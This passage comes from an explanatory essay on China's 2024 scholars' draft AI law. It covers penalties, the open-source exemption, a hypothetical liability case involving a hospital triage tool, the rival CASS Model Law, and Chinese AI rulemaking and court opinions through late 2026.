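In serious cases the maximum fine would rise to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Officials could also suspend the business, fine those responsible up to RMB 1 million each and ban them from senior posts for a time. State agencies would face orders to correct the violation and disciplinary action against staff, but no fines.

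The amounts match those in the Personal Information Protection Law, which also leaves unclear whether the lower or higher ceiling applies. Practice under the data laws suggests the higher one does. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion.

Article 93 lets officials reduce or waive administrative penalties for a company that has an effective compliance system, cooperates, corrects the violation and accepts punishment. A similar rule covers criminal penalties for developers and providers that admit guilt. Neither rule reduces compensation for victims. The leniency could encourage companies to invest in safety before anything goes wrong, provided officials test whether the compliance system works rather than just check that the documents exist.

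### The open-source exemption

Article 90 exempts open-source foundation models from the joint liability described above. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. The exemption in Article 90 looks unnecessary if all open-source AI is already outside the law.

The drafters' Chinese explanations partly resolve the puzzle. Zhang and Han both wrote 免费开源 in the symposium, and 免费 means free of charge, whereas "free" in the English phrase "free and open-source software" usually refers to the freedom to use and change the software. Article 90 therefore still matters for an open model that a company charges for. The law would apply to that company, but the company would not share liability for what customers did with the model.

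Zhang and Han differ on what the law should exclude. Zhang's exclusion covers free open-source AI itself, while Han's covers only the act of providing it, so developing it would still fall under the law. Under Han's version, the developer of a large free model might still have to assess its safety and work on value alignment. Article 95 in CSET's translation follows Zhang's broader version. Under that wording, a free open model powerful enough to count as critical AI would be exempt from every duty in the draft, including filing, yearly assessments and incident reports. Other rules would still apply, so a company offering the model to the public as a chatbot would have to comply with the Interim Measures.

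Han defended the exclusion by arguing that the provider of an open model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. This lack of control is a good reason not to hold the provider liable for other people's misuse, but a poor reason to drop safety tests before release, when the developer still controls the model completely. Testing beforehand matters more for an open model than for a closed service, because nobody can recall an open model once others have copied it.

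Critics also question the exemption from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares it to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and argues that liability should not depend on openness. The article on AI product liability likewise argues that no separate open-source defence is needed.

The EU's AI Act also has an open-source exemption, but Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds it very narrow. It does not release the most powerful models from their safety duties. Kazeeva also criticises the Act for not defining open-source AI precisely, which rewards companies for releasing models that are only partly open. The Chinese draft does not define open-source AI at all. In early 2024 Alibaba let anyone download its large Qwen models for free, but its licence required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask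 permission. A regulator could reasonably disagree with Alibaba about whether that was open source.

### An invented example: the hospital triage tool

A hypothetical company with an annual turnover of RMB 2 billion sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool is built on a free open-source model, and officials have designated it as critical AI because it affects people's lives. It ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, a nurse sends him to the waiting room, and he suffers lasting heart damage.

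To claim against the company, the patient must prove his injury and show that the ranking contributed to it. The company is then liable unless it proves that it was not at fault, perhaps with records showing that it had tested the tool on chest-pain cases, carried out its yearly assessments and told the hospital about known weaknesses. If a court awards the patient RMB 3 million and the company's insurance covers RMB 2 million, he can collect that amount from the insurer and the remaining RMB 1 million from the company.

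The hospital is a user, so it also pays if it was at fault. The patient would usually have to prove that fault. Liu Ruishuang (2025) explains in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* that Chinese medical liability generally depends on fault, with presumed fault and no-fault liability as exceptions. The patient's case would be fairly strong if nobody examined him, because Article 72 allows medical staff to use an AI decision only as a reference.

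The patient might prefer product liability, where he would have to prove a defect but the company's level of care would not matter. Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (2024), in *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, support treating medical AI as a product and reducing the patient's burden of proof.

The developer of the open model would owe him nothing under the draft, even if the error came from that model. He could still try an ordinary negligence claim against the developer under the Civil Code. Article 95 does not exempt the company, because it charges for its tool.

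Officials could not fine the company for the injury alone; they would need to find a violation, such as a missed yearly assessment. If the company then refused to correct it, the maximum fine would be RMB 1 million. In a serious case, the fixed ceiling would be RMB 50 million and the turnover ceiling would be RMB 100 million, which is 5% of RMB 2 billion. Officials would probably claim the power to fine up to RMB 100 million, though a good compliance system could reduce the fine to zero.

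If the tool were not critical AI, the patient would also have to prove that the company had breached one of its general duties, for instance by releasing the tool without a risk assessment. He could not rely on a missed yearly assessment, which is required only for critical AI. The company would hold most of the evidence. He could demand an explanation under Article 35, but the draft gives him no express right to see the risk assessment. The hospital's liability and both maximum fines would stay the same.

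## After publication: reception, the rival draft and Chinese lawmaking to December 2026

### How others described the draft

Foreign coverage often made the draft sound more official than it was. CSET published its translation, with its ambiguous introductory note, in May 2024. In September, TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, went further. It said that China itself had "circulated a preliminary draft of a comprehensive proposed AI law" and attributed much of the country's progress in regulating AI to Zhang's influence. The profile correctly calls her the first-listed author, but a reader would reasonably assume that she had written a government bill.

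Chinese state media caused similar confusion about the rival draft. The Global Times headline *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reads as if the government had issued the law, and readers learn only from the article itself that academic institutes had proposed it.

The lawyers McLellan and colleagues more cautiously described the two texts as competing proposals, intended mainly as conceptual models for discussion. They expected both to inform the eventual law because lawmakers would consult experts like their drafters. They also thought the Standing Committee might publish an official bill for comment in 2024 or 2025, but it did not.

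Early Chinese press comment came largely from the drafters. Cheng told Global Times that the draft, unlike the EU's AI Act, dealt with data use, intellectual property and particular industries. This overstates the difference, because the EU Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, although it leaves whether training infringes copyright to other EU laws.

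### The CASS Model Law

The team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 2.0 of its Model Law on 16 April 2024, a month after the scholars' draft. The biggest difference between the two is that the Model Law would make some developers get permission before they start work.

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (DigiChina, 2023) would have a National AI Office keep a negative list of AI products and services, chosen for their economic and social importance and the harm they could do if attacked or misused. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a permit. Only organisations established in China could apply, and the person in charge would have to be a Chinese citizen. The office would check the application within ten working days and decide within 45 days of accepting it, with a possible ten-day extension. A permit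 holder would have to apply again if technical improvements or new uses changed the risks.

Version 1.0 required filing for everything not on the list. The team relaxed this in version 2.0. Zhou Hui explained at the Beihang symposium that services would have to file only if they had at least a certain number of users, and that companies that only developed AI would not have to file.

| Issue | CASS Model Law | Scholars' draft |
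|---|---|---|
| Riskiest AI | Permit before development or provision | Filing after officials designate it as critical AI |
| Other AI | Filing above a user threshold (2.0); general duties | General duties |
| Regulator | One national AI authority | Existing departments with a coordination mechanism |
| Foundation models | Special rules for development, with some relief from personal data duties | Critical AI above an unspecified level |
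| Open source | Reduced or no liability for free open-source providers, under certain conditions | Free open-source AI excluded from the law |
| Copyrighted training data | Free use in some cases, compulsory licences in others | Free use under three conditions, with the source marked |
| Liability | Relief for companies that took due care; a safe harbour for generative AI (3.0) | Presumption of fault for critical AI; lighter penalties for compliant companies |

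Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. "Centralised" is accurate, since Zhou wanted a single authority to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), where several agencies regulate the same thing and get in each other's way.

The word "precautionary" describes only the Model Law's permits. Under version 2.0, a start-up with few users would not have to file anything, and companies would get tax relief for spending on safety. The Model Law also proposes special AI zones, whose host cities would have more freedom to set their own rules. The scholars' draft is stricter in at least one respect, because it would make providers of critical AI prove that they were not at fault.

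Both drafts are tiered, with heavier duties on riskier AI, as McLellan and colleagues noted. They differ mainly in when officials intervene. If the negative list included powerful foundation models, the Model Law would let officials examine a developer's safeguards before training began. Under the scholars' draft, officials would leave that developer alone until they designated its model, and perhaps for longer if the developer described the work as research. The Model Law's permits would therefore do more to address dangers that arise inside a laboratory, but they would also slow down companies that change their models often and give one office a great deal of power over who may compete.

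Version 3.0 came out in June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the negative list and adds protection for whistleblowers, more support for small companies and a procedure for checking whether other laws suit AI. Its safe harbour for generative AI is meant for cases where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it. In those cases, the scholars' draft would require the injured person to prove causation.

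All five names on the comparison by Wang and colleagues also appear among the 30 creators of version 3.0. The comparison doesn't obviously favour the Model Law, though, and it praises the scholars' draft for keeping barriers to entry low.

### Whether to legislate at all

The Beihang symposium of May 2024 was titled "AI law: necessity and feasibility", but none of its eight contributors argued for waiting to legislate. They disagreed about what the law should do.

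Zhou argued that the existing rules ranked too low and covered too little. Cheng reported a more practical complaint from companies. They could not tell how the safety evaluation of a large model related to the separate ethics review, and they sometimes had to repeat work. A law could create a single procedure for both.

Zhao Jingwu, writing with Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher at Beihang, came closest to answering the objection that AI was changing too fast. They argued that its risks had become fairly stable and easy to classify, because newer systems such as Sora and Claude had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers could imagine. They also criticised their colleagues for treating risk as the main subject. They wanted the law to promote innovation first, mostly through the market, with the state stepping in where the market fails. One of their examples of market failure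 is a dominant company that releases a cheap, inferior product just to take resources from smaller competitors.

Their confidence about the risks looks premature now that AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own. Zheng gave a safer answer to the same objection, arguing that even the Civil Code, a far more mature law, left many gaps, and that an AI law should leave out matters without a consensus, such as property rights in data.

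The more serious case for delay came from the legislature's own staff. Wang Hongyu, who directs the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, spoke at a conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024. According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he warned against exaggerating AI's early risks and mentioned Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which is often blamed for holding back the British car industry. He wanted to proceed in stages:

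- interpret existing laws to settle urgent questions, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work
- authorise local governments or the State Council to make rules for particular uses, as with driverless cars
- pass "small, fast, and nimble" laws, or amend existing ones, where industry has an urgent problem

This plan lets lawmakers learn from each step before they commit to a general law. But the first two steps cannot do everything the scholars wanted. For example, a court interpreting the Civil Code cannot create a presumption of fault for critical AI. The newsletter's author concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and that forecast has held so far.

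### The bill drops out of the plan

In May 2024, the State Council's legislative plan again listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit, and the Ministry of Science and Technology confirmed this in August. The Standing Committee's plan was vaguer, listing only legislative projects related to the "healthy development" of AI, according to Wang and colleagues.

In 2025 the State Council also adopted the vaguer wording. Its plan included advancing legislative work on the healthy development of AI but no longer listed a draft AI law, which removed the only official entry that had named one. The new wording could still mean a single general law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

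Shi Jianzhong, the head of Zhang's institute at CUPL, kept arguing for legislation. In July 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that China needed a law to promote AI as well as regulate it, because the international environment was creating obstacles for the industry. MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* (2024) reports that he also wanted one system for the data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and another for using the finished model. The scholars' draft distinguishes developers from providers but gives most duties to both, so Shi's idea is closer to the layers Zhang had proposed in 2023 than to the draft she led.

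He repeated the call for legislation in Legal Daily on 24 December 2025. By then the bill had been missing from the State Council's plan for seven months. MLex described the article as reopening the debate.

### Smaller rules in the meantime

While the general law was pending, the internet regulator and three other agencies issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September. Providers must add a visible or audible label to content that could confuse the public, and must put a label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated.

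Article 48 of the scholars' draft requires the same combination of labels as the 2025 rules, but both texts build on the deep synthesis provisions of 2023, so the similarity is little evidence that the draft influenced the rules. The 2025 rules go further by requiring platforms to look for labels. This helps when a picture made on one service is posted on another, though removing the metadata defeats the invisible label.

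Zhang wrote a commentary on the labelling rules. Geopolitechs' *Professor Zhang Linghan* introduces the commentary and describes her as an active contributor to China's consultations on AI regulation. The newsletter's author, who calls her a close friend, does not say which rules she worked on.

The legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, to add a clause on AI. Under the clause, the state is to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendment fits Wang Hongyu's preference for amending existing laws. Like the scholars' draft, the clause both promotes and controls AI, but it imposes no specific duties on companies and gives no new rights to people harmed by AI.

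China also continued to make rules for particular uses of AI. Interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The scholars' draft had included a related subject, social robots, among its nine special uses.

### The Supreme People's Court steps in

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 opinions on how judges should apply existing law to disputes involving AI. In its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court said it had relied on the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and other statutes because China still had no dedicated AI law.

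Under the third opinion, an injured person must prove fault unless a law provides otherwise. When assessing fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how much harm it could do and whether the defendant could technically have prevented that harm. The scholars' draft would reverse the burden of proof for critical AI.

Physical products such as driverless cars come under product liability. Sun Haoliang, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, said in Legal Daily that the court distinguishes them from generative AI, which mainly produces information. The patient in the triage example might therefore find it hard to bring a product liability claim today, because the tool that misjudged him was software.

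The court adapts the Civil Code's notice rule to generative AI that defames someone or invades their privacy. A provider that receives a notice and does not stop generating the content in time is liable for the damage. Article 87 of the draft adapts the same rule, but for cases where a user violates someone's rights with AI. The court's version also covers false statements that a model makes up by itself. Chinese judges had already reached different results in such cases. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions one case in which the provider was not liable for what its model made up and another, involving made-up crimes, in which the provider was liable.

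The court said developers may generally train AI models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has clearly refused. They need consent if training would significantly affect the person's rights. To judge what is reasonable, courts consider how necessary the data is to the model, how sensitive it is and what use the person could have expected when making it public.

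The court left open the copyright question that Wang Hongyu had given as an example for interpretation. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) reports that an explanatory text by court officials sets out the disagreement over whether training counts as free use. Supporters compared training to human learning and argued that asking millions of scattered owners for permission would cost too much. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce the works they trained on or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the existing rules on free use cannot accommodate training.

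The last objection is also the best argument for something like Article 24 of the scholars' draft, because if the Copyright Law has no room for an exemption, only the legislature can create one. The court also left open whether AI output can have copyright, which the scholars' draft would allow. The court's drafters plan to guide lower courts with selected cases and answers to judges' questions until there is more agreement.

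The opinions help claimants more than the draft does in one respect. They require a developer that denies infringing intellectual property to produce its data sources, its training records and an explanation of how the model works. Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Yicai that this was the most groundbreaking part, because it lets courts look inside the "black box". An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel usually has no other way to find out.

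Judges may find that open-source developers who supply code modules for free are not liable for what others do with the modules, provided that the developers publicly explained what the modules do and their safety risks. Other open-source developers can get some relief, depending on their licence, security measures and disclosure. In their explanation, the officials stress that the supplier cannot control later users, as Han did in 2024.

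The court's exemption is narrower than the draft's, however. Article 90 of the draft has no such disclosure condition, and Article 95 would exempt free open-source AI from the law entirely. The court's condition gives developers a reason to test a module before releasing it, because they cannot honestly describe risks they have not looked for. It is unclear whether a complete model counts as a "code module".

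### Is there evidence of influence?

These similarities do not show that officials borrowed from the scholars' draft. Chinese law already included fault, notice rules and labels before March 2024, and the drafters and the court could draw on the same statutes.

The court's own account is consistent with academic influence but does not identify any. According to People's Court Daily, a drafting team began work in 2025. It studied past cases, foreign law and difficult questions from judges, and consulted lower courts, companies, scholars and government departments. The court thanked experts as a group.

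There is better evidence that officials consult people like Zhang, whose advisory work both TIME and Geopolitechs mention. Wang and colleagues add that experts substantially shaped the Personal Information Protection Law, so academic proposals can influence Chinese legislation. But none of these accounts connects a clause in a later rule to the 2024 draft, and the opinions depart from or omit some of the draft's boldest proposals.

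### A law back on the agenda, and Zhang's position in 2026

Official interest in a broad law returned in 2026. Plans published in May called for comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development, which suggested a law wider than another amendment. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, called for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Zhejiang University published another academic draft in October. On 3 November the planning agency repeated that China would speed up AI legislation, and the news site ifeng reported that it also promised safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The authorities had still not published an official text for public comment.

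In her July 2026 interview with The Paper, Zhang described AI legislation as a system of rules rather than a single law. This sounds like a retreat from the 96-article draft, and it suits a government that had spent two years issuing narrower rules.

The change is probably smaller than it sounds. In 2024 Zhang already wanted the law to work like the general part of a civil code, with details to follow. Zheng was more direct, writing in the symposium that "an AI law" and "AI legislation" were different things and that one statute could not solve every problem. But the order may have changed. Their plan started with the general law, whereas China has so far made the surrounding rules first.

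In the interview she also added liability for AI agents and a kind of harm she called "data information damage" to her list of problems. The draft has no separate article on either. Agents are hard to fit into the draft because it divides responsibility among developers, providers and users. If a user asks an agent to book a trip and it buys the wrong tickets through another company's service, the user may not have been careless, and the two providers can blame each other. Article 86 would not settle the dispute, because it has no formula for dividing liability.
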